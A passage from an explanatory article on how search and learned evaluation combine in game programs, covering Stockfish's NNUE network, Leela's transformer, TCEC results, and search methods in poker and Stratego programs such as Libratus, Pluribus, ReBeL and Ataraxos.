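More than 99.9% of the weights are in the first layer, where the program rarely needs most of them. It can't skip weights this way in the other layers, so Nasu kept those layers very small. They use 8-bit whole numbers because a processor can multiply many of these in a single instruction. The network limits the values passed between layers to the range from 0 to 1, which makes them easy to store as 8-bit numbers.

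Nasu put search speed first, choosing a network size that would let the program search as many positions per second as it had with the linear evaluation. Nasu's document contains no experiments, so the evidence that the design improved play comes from the programs that adopted it.

### The replacement of Stockfish's evaluation

In 2019 Hisayori Noda, a shogi programmer known as Nodchip, built an NNUE evaluation into Stockfish 10 as a proof of concept. Another shogi programmer, Motohiro Isozaki, had predicted that NNUE could add about 100 Elo points. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* calls this prediction unbelievable, but it was nearly right.

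Stockfish's developers merged the network into the main program on 6 August 2020. In 60,000 fast games against the same program with the hand-written evaluation, the network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It scored 63%, a gain of 92.8 Elo points. In another 40,000 games, with twice the time and eight threads, the gain was 89.5 points.

The program gained this strength even though the network slowed its search. According to a passage of Stockfish's documentation reproduced in the Lichess forum thread *SF wiki exploration*, the program typically examines about half as many positions per second with NNUE. The 90 points are therefore the net effect of a better evaluation and a slower search. They don't show how well the network would play without search.

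The developers also used search to train the network. They scored millions of positions with searches of moderate depth, and the network learned from those scores to estimate in one step what such a search would return, much as AlphaZero's policy learns to match the results of its own search. Stockfish then ran a new search using the improved estimates.

The search algorithm stayed, but some of its rules had to change to suit the network. Two days after the merge, a developer made futility pruning apply more often, explaining in the commit message that after such a radical change of evaluation the search seemed far from optimal, particularly the parts that use the evaluation of the current position (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20200808-0635*, 2020).

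Stockfish 12 came out in September 2020, and its developers reported that it would typically win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 11. Doggers put the difference at about 130 Elo points in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. That figure exceeds 90 because it also includes the retuned search and every other change since January. On the Computer Chess Index lists, the new version gained 168 points in short games, 105 in long ones and 90 in very long ones. On all three lists, these are the largest gains between successive versions from Stockfish 9 to Stockfish 18.

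Stockfish was still improving before it adopted NNUE. By its developers' measurements, Stockfish 11, which used a hand-written evaluation, was 50 points stronger than the previous version and 150 points stronger than the one that had lost to AlphaZero. NNUE then added more in a single step than most releases had.

For almost three years Stockfish kept both evaluations, using the network for balanced positions and the hand-written code when one side was far ahead in material, where a rough but quick score was good enough. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, this split added about 20 points at first. By July 2023 it added only about 2. The developers removed the old evaluation that month, after three tests of 100,000 games each showed that removing it lost between 1.7 and 2.4 points. According to the message accompanying the change (Next Chess Move, *Remove classical evaluation*), they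 had kept the code partly in the hope that it would suggest new inputs for the network or ideas for the search. It never did, and it made up roughly a quarter of the program. By then the hand-written evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network.

Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without the hand-written evaluation. Its developers added a second, smaller network to evaluate lopsided positions quickly, as the hand-written evaluation had done. They removed the small network in Stockfish 19 because it had performed poorly in some of those positions. Stockfish's scores had also kept the scale of the hand-written evaluation, in which +1 meant an advantage of one pawn, as it did for Shannon. Since Stockfish 15.1, in 2022, +1 has meant a particular likelihood of winning.

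| Version | Date | Elo gain in the developers' tests, or as stated | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First NNUE version | August 2020 | 92.8 and 89.5 | Same program with hand-written evaluation |
| Stockfish 12 | September 2020 | About 130 (Doggers) | Stockfish 11 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | February 2024 | Up to 27 | Stockfish 16 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | Up to 46 | Stockfish 16 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | Up to 46 | Stockfish 17 |
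| Stockfish 19 | September 2026 | Up to 44 | Stockfish 18 |

These gains can't simply be added up, because the figure for Stockfish 17 already includes the progress made in 16.1, and "up to" means that each recent figure is the best of several tests. The differences are smaller in the Computer Chess Index, where Stockfish 18 leads Stockfish 17 by 31, 10 and 27 points on the three lists. This is probably partly because the developers test with deliberately unbalanced openings, which produce fewer draws and so make differences in strength easier to see.

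### Training data from Leela

Much of the network's later improvement came from data supplied by Leela Chess Zero. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the Leela team provided billions of training positions for Stockfish 14 in 2021. Stockfish's developers called Leela's open data essential for training their networks when they announced Stockfish 17. Stockfish 18 used over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations, and Stockfish 19 used hundreds of billions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

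Stockfish's network learns from Leela's through distillation, in which a small or fast network learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower system. Leela's network is far too slow for alpha-beta search. Monroe and colleagues report that its recent 191-million-parameter version needs 7.6 billion arithmetic operations for one evaluation. The last three layers of Nasu's original network need about 17,000 multiplications, and Stockfish's present network, although larger, is of the same fast type. It can learn to approximate Leela's evaluations quickly, and the search makes up for at least some of the errors.

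Stockfish's search has also kept changing. Stockfish 18 introduced a heavily refined search that uses correction history, which adjusts the network's evaluations according to patterns found during the search. The developers say this helps the program recognise stalemates and fortresses (positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely). The release also gave the network inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. On the most powerful hardware, Stockfish 18 examines over 500 million positions per second. Yet *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) still describes Stockfish's core algorithm as largely that of the classical engines.

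### Leela's transformer

Leela follows AlphaZero's design and guides MCTS with a large network that runs on graphics cards. Its developers also replaced the evaluation and kept the search. The earlier networks were convolutional. Each layer in such a network combines information from neighbouring squares, so linking opposite corners of the board takes several layers. The newer networks are transformers, the type used in language models, and can combine information from any two squares in a single layer.

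In the design Monroe and colleagues describe, the network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input. For every position, it calculates how strongly each square should attend to each of the others, based partly on what stands on them and partly on the geometry of the board. In one example, the geometric part links a rook to the squares it could reach, while the other part picks out important pieces. Together they direct attention from the rook's square to a pinned enemy knight.

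The team trained the network on games that an earlier version of Leela had played against itself, using 600 steps of search per move. The new network had the same training targets as AlphaZero's and became stronger than the network that generated the games. In preliminary experiments, it made almost no difference whether a convolutional network or a transformer had guided the search that produced the data. Monroe and colleagues conclude that the strength of the searching player matters far more for training than the type of network it uses.

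They then ran Leela with its old convolutional network, which had 195 million parameters, against Leela with the new network, which had 191 million. The two versions played 2,000 games at each of three time limits, set so that the old version could run about 160,000, 320,000 or 640,000 simulations per game.

| Simulations per game (old network) | Wins, draws and losses for the transformer | Elo gain |
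|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 846, 931, 223 | 112 |
| 320,000 | 806, 1,008, 186 | 111 |
| 640,000 | 779, 1,031, 190 | 105 |

Like the Stockfish test of August 2020, this experiment changed the network and kept the search, and the gain was similar in size. More search did little to cancel the advantage of the better network: quadrupling the thinking time reduced the gain by only 7 points, which is within the margin of error. However, the test covered a narrow range of thinking times, and both versions always searched substantially. The network can also choose moves without search, but Leela uses it with MCTS in tournaments.

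### Tournament results

The main public contest between the two programs is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which runs a league, a knockout cup and a Swiss tournament each season. A Swiss tournament has a fixed number of rounds and pairs players with similar scores. The league ends in a superfinal, normally 100 games, between its top two programs.

Using transformer networks, Leela has finished ahead of Stockfish to win several of the shorter events. The first was Cup 11 in January 2023, with 32 programs. According to *LCZero Wins TCEC Cup 11* (2023), the final was tied after the regular games, with one win each and ten draws, and Leela won on the second pair of tie-break games. Leela also won Swiss 6 and Swiss 7, which had about 40 entrants each. In Swiss 7 it scored 15.5 points out of 22, and Stockfish came second with 14.5. Chessdom, a chess news site, reports that Stockfish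 tied its match with Leela but dropped points against weaker programs.

These victories show that Leela can compete with Stockfish, but they rest on few games between the two. The superfinals give a much larger sample, and Stockfish has won every one of them since Season 18. Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, lists Leela's scores in the six seasons before the latest:

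| Season | Stockfish | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 58.5 | Leela 41.5 |
| 24 | 52 | Leela 48 |
| 25 | 52 | Leela 48 |
| 26 | 57 | Leela 43 |
| 27 | 58.5 | Leela 41.5 |
| 28 (2025) | 57.5 | Leela 42.5 |
| 29 (2026) | 59 | Reckless 41 |

In Season 28 Stockfish won 36 games against Leela, lost 21 and drew 43. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Leela lost one game by running out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug in its time management. Even so, a 15-game lead is hard to attribute to accidents. The final score was almost exactly the same as in AlphaZero's 2018 win over Stockfish, but in Stockfish's favour. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* adds that Stockfish also won the cup and the Swiss tournament that season.

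Leela did not reach the Season 29 superfinal in April 2026. Reckless took its place, a newer program that, like Stockfish, combines alpha-beta search with an NNUE evaluation. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat Reckless to win its 19th title and its 12th in a row. Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the league stage, but Blass discounts this because the two played so few games there.

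The gap between the two programs is larger on rating lists than in the superfinals. Dionisopoulos and colleagues cite the Computer Chess Rating Lists for April 2026, which rated Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in games with 15 minutes for 40 moves. A 208-point gap predicts a score of about 77% for Stockfish, far above its 57.5% in the Season 28 superfinal. Hardware probably explains much of the difference, since Leela's strength depends heavily on its graphics cards and TCEC provides very powerful ones.

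Since hardware matters this much, and the two programs use different networks, their results don't show whether alpha-beta or MCTS is the better search. Each search suits its program's evaluation. Alpha-beta needs scores for single positions almost instantly, and NNUE can supply them on an ordinary processor. MCTS can work with far fewer evaluations, so it can use a large network, and it also uses the network's move probabilities. Leela ran about 20,000 simulations per second with its old network on the graphics cards in Monroe and colleagues' experiment, while Stockfish can examine hundreds of millions of positions per second on the best processors.

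## Poker and Stratego: search when information is hidden

Chess programs work backwards from the values of future positions. That method fails in poker and Stratego, where the value of a position depends on what the players believe about each other's cards or pieces, and those beliefs depend on how the players choose their moves. Researchers therefore developed other kinds of search. Programs using these methods beat leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017 and six-player poker in 2019, and beat the most successful active Stratego player in 2025.

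### Why ordinary look-ahead fails

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate the problem with a game they call Rock-Paper-Scissors+. It follows the usual rules, except that when either player chooses Scissors, the winner gains 2 points and the loser loses 2, instead of 1 each. Player 1 chooses first but keeps the choice secret until player 2 has chosen. The table gives player 1's points:

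| Player 1's choice | Player 2 plays Rock | Player 2 plays Paper | Player 2 plays Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The best strategy for both players is to choose Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%. If player 2 does this, Rock is worth 0.4 × 0 − 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0 to player 1. Paper and Scissors are also worth 0.

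Suppose a program plays as player 1 and looks one step ahead, as a chess program would, with a perfect evaluation that gives the true value of each position when both sides play their best. The positions after Rock, Paper and Scissors all have the value 0, so the search can't distinguish the 40/40/20 mix from playing Rock every time. But if the program always plays Rock, its opponent can switch to Paper and win a point in every game.

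A chess position has the same value no matter how likely a player was to reach it, but in Rock-Paper-Scissors+, Rock is worth 0 only if player 1 doesn't choose it too often. The one-step search treats player 2's strategy as fixed, but player 2 would adapt to whatever player 1 does. A better evaluation wouldn't help, because the values are already exact.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Most strong poker programs try to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average against any opponent if the players alternate seats. The 40/40/20 mix is the equilibrium strategy in Rock-Paper-Scissors+. A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses on average than an equilibrium strategy when each faces the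 opponent that best counters it.

The usual way to find such a strategy is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play. Every competitive Texas hold'em program of at least the previous six years had used some version of it, according to Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, their 2019 paper on Pluribus. In a game with only one decision, it works like this:

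1. The program starts with a random strategy and a regret of 0 for every move.
2. It plays a game against a copy of itself.
3. For each move, it works out the result that move would have had, subtracts the average result of its current strategy, and adds the difference to the move's regret.
4. It gives each move a new probability in proportion to its regret, or zero if the regret is negative.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and keeps the average of all the strategies it has used.

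Suppose player 1 starts Rock-Paper-Scissors+ by choosing each move a third of the time, and player 2 plays Rock. Player 1's Rock, Paper and Scissors score 0, +1 and −2, for an average of −0.33.

| Move | Old probability | Points against Rock | Regret after the update | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 33% | 0 | 0 + 0.33 = 0.33 | 20% |
| Paper | 33% | +1 | 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 | 80% |
| Scissors | 33% | −2 | −2 + 0.33 = −1.67 | 0% |

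If player 2 plays Scissors in the next game, player 1's new strategy scores 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.2 on average, while always playing Rock would score +2. Rock's regret rises by the difference, 3.2, to 3.53, and its probability jumps to 87%. The strategy keeps swinging, but if both players learn by the same method, each player's average strategy over all games approaches 40/40/20.

A poker hand contains several decisions, so the program keeps separate regrets for each situation a player can face. After a simulated hand, it calculates how much better or worse each alternative to one player's decisions would have done, including the further decisions that alternative would have led to. It can do this because it plays every side and has access to every player's strategy. The word "counterfactual" refers to these results of moves the player did not make.

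### Libratus: refining a blueprint during play

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards, up to five public cards appear over four rounds of betting, and players can bet any number of their chips. The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for a computer to go through even once. The version with fixed bet sizes has only about 10¹³, and researchers essentially solved it in 2015 with a form of CFR.

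Libratus therefore began with a simplified game, which Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. This game allowed only certain bet sizes, mostly simple fractions or multiples of the pot. In the last two rounds it treated similar hands as identical, which reduced the 2.4 billion possible hands in the final round to 1.25 million groups. Running CFR on the simplified game produced the blueprint strategy. The blueprint was detailed for the first two rounds, and Libratus usually followed it there. It was rough for the last two, so Libratus used it only to estimate what each hand was worth.

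From the third betting round on, Libratus searched during play. It set up a more detailed version of the rest of the hand, without grouping cards, and solved it with CFR. This method, called subgame solving, is harder than searching from a chess position because the right strategy in one part of the game can depend on parts the players never reach.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game called Coin Toss to show that the right strategy in one part of a game can depend on payoffs in another part. Only player 1 sees how a coin lands. Player 1 can sell it, which on average earns $0.50 for heads and loses $0.50 for tails, or play on and let player 2 guess. A correct guess costs player 1 $1, and a wrong one earns player 1 $1. Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time. Playing on is then worth as much as selling, whichever way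 the coin landed, and player 1 breaks even overall. If the two selling prices are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time. The rules and payoffs of the guessing part are the same in both cases, so a program that analyzed only that part could not find the right strategy.

A simple remedy, called unsafe subgame solving, is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Suppose that in the blueprint, player 1 plays on three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. When player 1 plays on, the coin then has a 60% chance of being heads, so the search always guesses heads. Player 1 can exploit this by selling every head for $0.50 and playing on with every tail for $1, for an average profit of $0.75.

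Safe subgame solving lets the opponent choose, in its calculation, between entering the subgame and taking a fixed payoff. The choice is made separately for each hand the opponent might hold, and the payoff equals what that hand earns against the blueprint. If the search always guessed heads in Coin Toss, player 1 would take the fixed payoff with heads and enter the subgame with tails, so the solution has to guard against tails as well.

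Earlier safe methods used cautious upper limits for these payoffs and did worse than unsafe solving in matches between programs. Libratus used estimates instead. Brown and Sandholm proved that if the estimates are wrong by at most Δ, the result is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that changes only the parts being solved. Some hands could reach a situation only through an earlier mistake by the opponent, so Libratus could safely let those hands do slightly better.

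Libratus could also respond to bets that were missing from the simplified game. Earlier programs would round a bet of, for example, $150 to $100 or $200 and respond to that bet instead. Libratus added the actual bet and solved the rest of the hand again, which is called nested subgame solving. It still usually rounded bets in the first two rounds, but its blueprint included many bet sizes for those rounds.

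Researchers measure poker results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), where the big blind is a forced bet at the start of the hand. A player who always folds loses 750 mbb, and professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin, according to Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, a paper on a rival program. To test safe solving, Brown and Sandholm used three smaller poker games for which they could calculate exploitability exactly. A lower number is better:

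| Method in the final round | Small two-round game (mbb) | Large two-round game (mbb) | Three-round game (mbb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe subgame solving | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe subgame solving | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe search gave the best result in one game, but in another it was almost ten times as exploitable as no search. Safe search cut exploitability by more than a factor of four in all three games. In a separate test with unfamiliar bet sizes, exploitability was 1,465 mbb with rounding and 119 mbb with nested safe solving.

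In the full game, the team played Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their own earlier program and the winner of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb, with a margin of error of 15. With search, Libratus won by 63, with a margin of error of 28. Some of this difference may not come from analyzing each hand more deeply, since removing the blueprint's rarest actions in the later rounds raised its result from −8 to +18. But removing them also made the strategy more predictable, and the version with search did better without this change.

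In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in the two-player game: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. The players shared a $200,000 prize pool, most of it divided according to their results. Libratus won by an average of 147 mbb per hand, or about 17,600 big blinds in total. If the hands are treated as independent, the probability of winning by that much through luck is about 0.0002. Each night, Libratus computed responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most in the first round and added them to the blueprint, filling gaps in its strategy during the match.

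The blueprint took millions of processor-core hours and terabytes of memory to compute, and Libratus used 100 processors during the match.

### Pluribus: several continuations at the depth limit

Libratus avoided the problem of Rock-Paper-Scissors+ because its search ran to the end of the hand, where the rules determine the result. Searching that far takes too long early in a hand or with many players. Brown and colleagues found a way to stop sooner by letting the opponent choose, at the depth limit, among several strategies for the rest of the game, each of which gives the position a different value.

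In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, these strategies could be always playing Rock, always playing Paper and always playing Scissors. Player 2 can't tell player 1's three possible moves apart, so player 2 has to choose the same strategy after each of them. Each position now has three values instead of one, given by its row in the first table. Rock, for example, has the values 0, −1 and +2. The −1 lets the search account for the fact that always playing Rock loses to Paper. The search finds the 40/40/20 mix because only that mix guarantees an average of 0 against all three strategies.

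The number of possible strategies in poker is enormous, but a few are enough in practice because the opponent can choose a different one in every situation that looks different to them. Ten strategies in each of 100 such situations give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. One can start with the blueprint and make variants that fold, call or raise more often, for instance by multiplying every probability of folding by ten and rescaling.

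Brown and colleagues tested the method in a small program called Modicum, which they matched against two champion programs that played from precomputed tables. The numbers are Modicum's winnings in mbb, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
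| Search with several values per position | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Like the Stockfish test of August 2020, this comparison changes one part of the program at a time, but here the search varies while the evaluation comes from the same blueprint. Against Baby Tartanian8, most of the gain came from adding any search, even the kind that fails in Rock-Paper-Scissors+. In experiments on two recreational games, *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) similarly found that a player with limited look-ahead who knew the equilibrium values of positions often did as well as perfect play allows, although the paper also proved that such values are not enough in general. Modicum's opponents also followed fixed strategies, so they could not adapt to exploit a faulty search as strong human players might.

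Modicum took 700 core hours to prepare and played on a four-core processor. Baby Tartanian8 took about 2 million core hours to prepare, and Slumbot took about 250,000.

Brown and Sandholm then adapted the method for Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit hold'em. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. There may be many equilibria, and if players choose their strategies from different ones, the combination may not be an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong humans consistently, without a theoretical guarantee.

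Pluribus mostly follows its blueprint in the first betting round and searches from then on. At the search's depth limit, every player still in the hand can choose among four continuations: the blueprint and versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. Pluribus estimates the results by playing out the rest of the hand with the chosen strategies. To stay unpredictable, it works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding before acting with its actual cards.

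Computing the blueprint took eight days on a 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors, and each search took 1 to 33 seconds.

In 2019, Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. They used a statistical method called AIVAT to remove much of the effect of luck from the results.

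| | Five humans and one Pluribus | One human and five copies of Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | Five at a time from a group of 13 | Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, separately |
| Hands | 10,000 | 5,000 each |
| Pluribus's winnings | 48 mbb | 32 mbb |
| Standard error | 25 mbb | 15 mbb |
| One-tailed p-value | 0.028 | 0.014 |

If each chip were worth a dollar, 48 mbb would be about $5 a hand, according to Facebook AI. The statistical evidence is much weaker than for Libratus because both margins are only about two standard errors from zero. In the matches against single humans, Pluribus's win over Elias was significant on its own, but its win over Ferguson was not (p = 0.107). Still, Pluribus came out ahead in both experiments, and its win rate stayed fairly steady over the 12 days of the first, when opponents could have looked for weaknesses.

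Carnegie Mellon University called the new search algorithm the main breakthrough behind Pluribus. Both experiments used the complete program, so they do not show how much the search contributed. The Modicum results are better evidence on that point, though they come from two-player poker.

### DeepStack and ReBeL: learned values for beliefs

Libratus and Pluribus evaluated positions with strategies that CFR had computed in advance by self-play over simplified games, rather than with neural networks. Two other poker programs, DeepStack and ReBeL, combined search with learned value networks, as AlphaZero does, but they had to redefine what counts as a position to do so.

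*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a simple card game. Two players each receive one of 52 cards and take turns to fold, call or raise. In a modified version, neither player may look at their own card, and only a referee sees both. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, which makes 3 × 52 = 156 probabilities. The referee then picks an action using the probabilities for the player's real card. Both players hear the announcement and see the action, so they can calculate how likely each player is to hold each card.

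The two games are strategically identical, but the one with the referee has no private information. A position in it, called a public belief state, consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. In a two-player game, this state has a definite value, so a network can learn to estimate that value, and a program can use the estimates at the depth limit of a search.

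DeepStack, from a team at the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, put this into practice in 2016. Its value network takes the pot size, the public cards and the probabilities of each player's possible hands, and returns a value for each hand. The probabilities change whenever the search changes its strategy, so DeepStack must rerun the network at every position on the depth limit in each iteration of CFR, whereas a chess program needs to evaluate such a position only once.

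DeepStack solves the current situation anew for every decision, without a blueprint strategy computed in advance. It then discards the solution, keeping only the probabilities of its own possible hands and a value for each hand its opponent might hold. Looking ahead only a few actions reduces the game's 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷, and allowing only a few bet sizes reduces them to about 10⁷. One consumer graphics card can solve the reduced problem in under five seconds.

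Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the network's error is below ε and CFR runs for T iterations, the strategy's exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. More search reduces only the second term, and halving it takes four times as many iterations. An inaccurate network therefore limits how close the program can be sure of getting to an equilibrium, however long it searches. The proof assumes that the search considers every possible bet, which DeepStack's does not.

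As with AlphaZero, the training data came from search. The team solved 10 million randomly generated poker situations with four public cards and trained a network on the solutions. The search then used that network to solve another million situations with three public cards, and the team trained a second network on those solutions for use earlier in the hand.

In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, which won by 492 mbb. Corrected for luck, the margin was 486, more than 20 standard errors from zero. DeepStack won by more than Libratus did, but against weaker opponents. The professionals did not specialise in the two-player game, and only 11 of them finished the 3,000 hands they had agreed to play. DeepStack beat those 11 by 394 mbb, and ten of the individual results were statistically significant.

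Brown, Sandholm and Amos also point out that nobody had shown DeepStack beating earlier leading programs, although its training took over a million core hours. Moravčík and colleagues tested it differently, using a program that is given the probabilities in its opponent's strategy and searches for simple ways to exploit them. This program won more than 3,000 mbb from each of several competition programs, including Slumbot, but lost more than 350 to DeepStack. The test cannot prove that DeepStack has no weaknesses, but the result suggests that its search removed a serious flaw of programs that relied on simplified games.

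ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues developed at Facebook, brought the method closer to AlphaZero's by drawing its training situations from self-play instead of generating them at random. It searches from the current public belief state, adds the result to the training data for its value network, and repeats the process from one of the belief states at the edge of the search. A policy network can supply the starting strategy for each search. In a shortened form of hold'em, a value network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful, while one trained by self-play did well. In games without hidden information, ReBeL reduces to an algorithm much like AlphaZero, apart from the type of search.

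ReBeL also has a simpler way to make its search safe. It picks a random iteration of CFR and acts as though all players were following that iteration's strategies. That strategy may be a poor one, but the opponent doesn't know which iteration it comes from, and on average ReBeL's play approximates an equilibrium. Brown and colleagues write that all earlier searching programs for such games, including Libratus, relied at least partly on unsafe search because the extra safety constraints made them weaker in practice.

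ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 mbb and Baby Tartanian8 by 9 mbb. It also played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had done best of the four humans who played Libratus, and won by 165 mbb with a standard error of 69. It took at most five seconds per decision, but generating its training data took up to 128 machines with eight GPUs each.

The main limitation of public belief states is their size, since the network needs a probability for everything a player might be holding. That is practical in Texas hold'em, where a player can have 1,326 different pairs of private cards, but Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces.

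### Ataraxos: search as one more policy update

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece attacks or is attacked. The amount of hidden information had discouraged search. DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, did not use a general search procedure and did not reach the level of the best humans. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes Ataraxos, a program that reached that level.

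Ataraxos learns through self-play without any search. One network learns to arrange the pieces, and another learns a policy for moving them and a value that predicts the result. The team then trained a belief network on games between the finished networks. The belief network uses what a player can see to predict the opponent's hidden pieces one after another, so Ataraxos can draw plausible arrangements without listing all 10³³ possibilities.

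Ataraxos searches before each move, though not when it arranges its pieces:

1. It draws a sample of possible boards from the belief network.
2. For each move it is considering, it plays the game forward from these boards, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. It stops after a fixed number of moves and averages the network's value estimates, which gives each candidate move a value Q.
4. It adjusts the network's move probabilities according to these values and picks a move at random from the adjusted policy.

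Step 4 has the same form as an update in training, but it applies only to the current decision and leaves the network unchanged. In simplified notation, the new policy y maximises

Σ Q(a) y(a) − 0.02 · KL(y, P) − 0.002 · KL(y, U)

where P is the network's policy, U is a nearly uniform policy and KL again measures how far y departs from each of them, as in Grill and colleagues' formula for AlphaZero's visit shares. If one ignores the last term, the solution multiplies each move's probability by e^(Q/0.02) and rescales. Suppose the network gives two moves 60% and 40%, and the search values them at 0.10 and 0.12. The second move's probability then rises to about 64%. A small difference in value shifts the policy considerably, but both moves remain possible, so Ataraxos stays unpredictable.

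In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and 15 Dutch championships. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. If the games were independent, the probability of such a one-sided result between equal players would be below 0.00026. The games were not fully independent, since Niemeijer could adapt from game to game, but this should have helped him because he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

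For the match against Niemeijer, Ataraxos used 1,000 rollouts, each reaching 40 moves ahead (counting both players' moves). This took about 1.26 seconds per move on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Sokota and colleagues also measured the strength of the same networks with different amounts of search:

| Depth in moves | Rollouts | Seconds per move | Elo (95% confidence interval) | Gain over no search |
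|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | None | 0.004 | 2095 (2091–2100) | 0 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.26 | 2169 (2153–2186) | 74 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.46 | 2189 (2165–2215) | 94 |
| 40 | 200 | 0.50 | 2189 (2164–2216) | 94 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 1.26 | 2218 (2177–2266) | 123 |

The lightest search in the table gave 60% of the full gain in about a fifth of the time. Greater depth and more rollouts helped by similar amounts, but the confidence intervals of the four searching versions overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain. Search was clearly better than no search. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of 123 points corresponds to a score of about 67%. Sokota and colleagues caution that Elo is an imperfect measure for Stratego because strong players have to act partly at random, which can shrink margins.

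Other versions used the full 40-move, 1,000-rollout search but changed one setting. When the team replaced the belief network with the assumption that the opponent plays at random, the rating fell from 2218 to 2148, still above the network without search. When they removed the penalty for departing from the network's policy, it fell to 1733, 362 points below the network without search. The rollouts assume that both players move as the network does, so without the penalty the search picked moves that exploited quirks of the network and failed against other opponents.

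Ataraxos also played Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per player, both without and with search. The belief network was not ready when the matches began, so Ataraxos started without search, and it won 50-game series against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. Niemeijer, ranked first, lost 26 to 21 with 3 draws. He then played 50 games against the version with search and lost 31 to 14 with 5 draws. Ataraxos's score rose from 55% to 67%, even though Niemeijer had by then seen its style and setups. Fifty games are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but the direction agrees with the Elo results. The team also applied the design to the three-player card game dou dizhu, where the version with search beat the same policy network without it over 10,000 deals.

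Training Ataraxos for Stratego cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, about a five-hundredth of the estimated cost of training DeepNash. It used 16 H100 processors for a week and another four for four days. Each search by Ataraxos updates the policy just once, so more rollouts only make the value estimates behind that update more accurate, whereas AlphaZero's tree keeps growing as long as the search runs. Sokota and colleagues expect that a more sophisticated search could keep improving the policy with additional computation.

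## What search adds: theory and experiments that vary it

Libratus, Modicum and Ataraxos all played better when their developers added search to an existing strategy. Researchers give three main reasons for such gains. First, search corrects some mistakes in the policy that guides it. Second, it can concentrate on the current position, whereas training has to prepare a network for every position that might arise. Third, it can calculate for longer when a position is hard. Experiments that vary the amount of search support the first reason and, in one small game, the second. In other experiments, search during play hardly helped on some tasks, and in a few cases more search made a program play worse.

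### Better moves than the network's own

An AlphaZero-type network learns to copy the results of its own search. DeepMind's figures for the final version of AlphaGo Zero show that, even after 40 days of training, the network played considerably worse without search. Silver and colleagues entered the full program and a player without search in an internal tournament with five seconds per move. The player without search used the same network and always chose the move the network rated most probable.

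| Player | Search | Elo |
|---|---|---|
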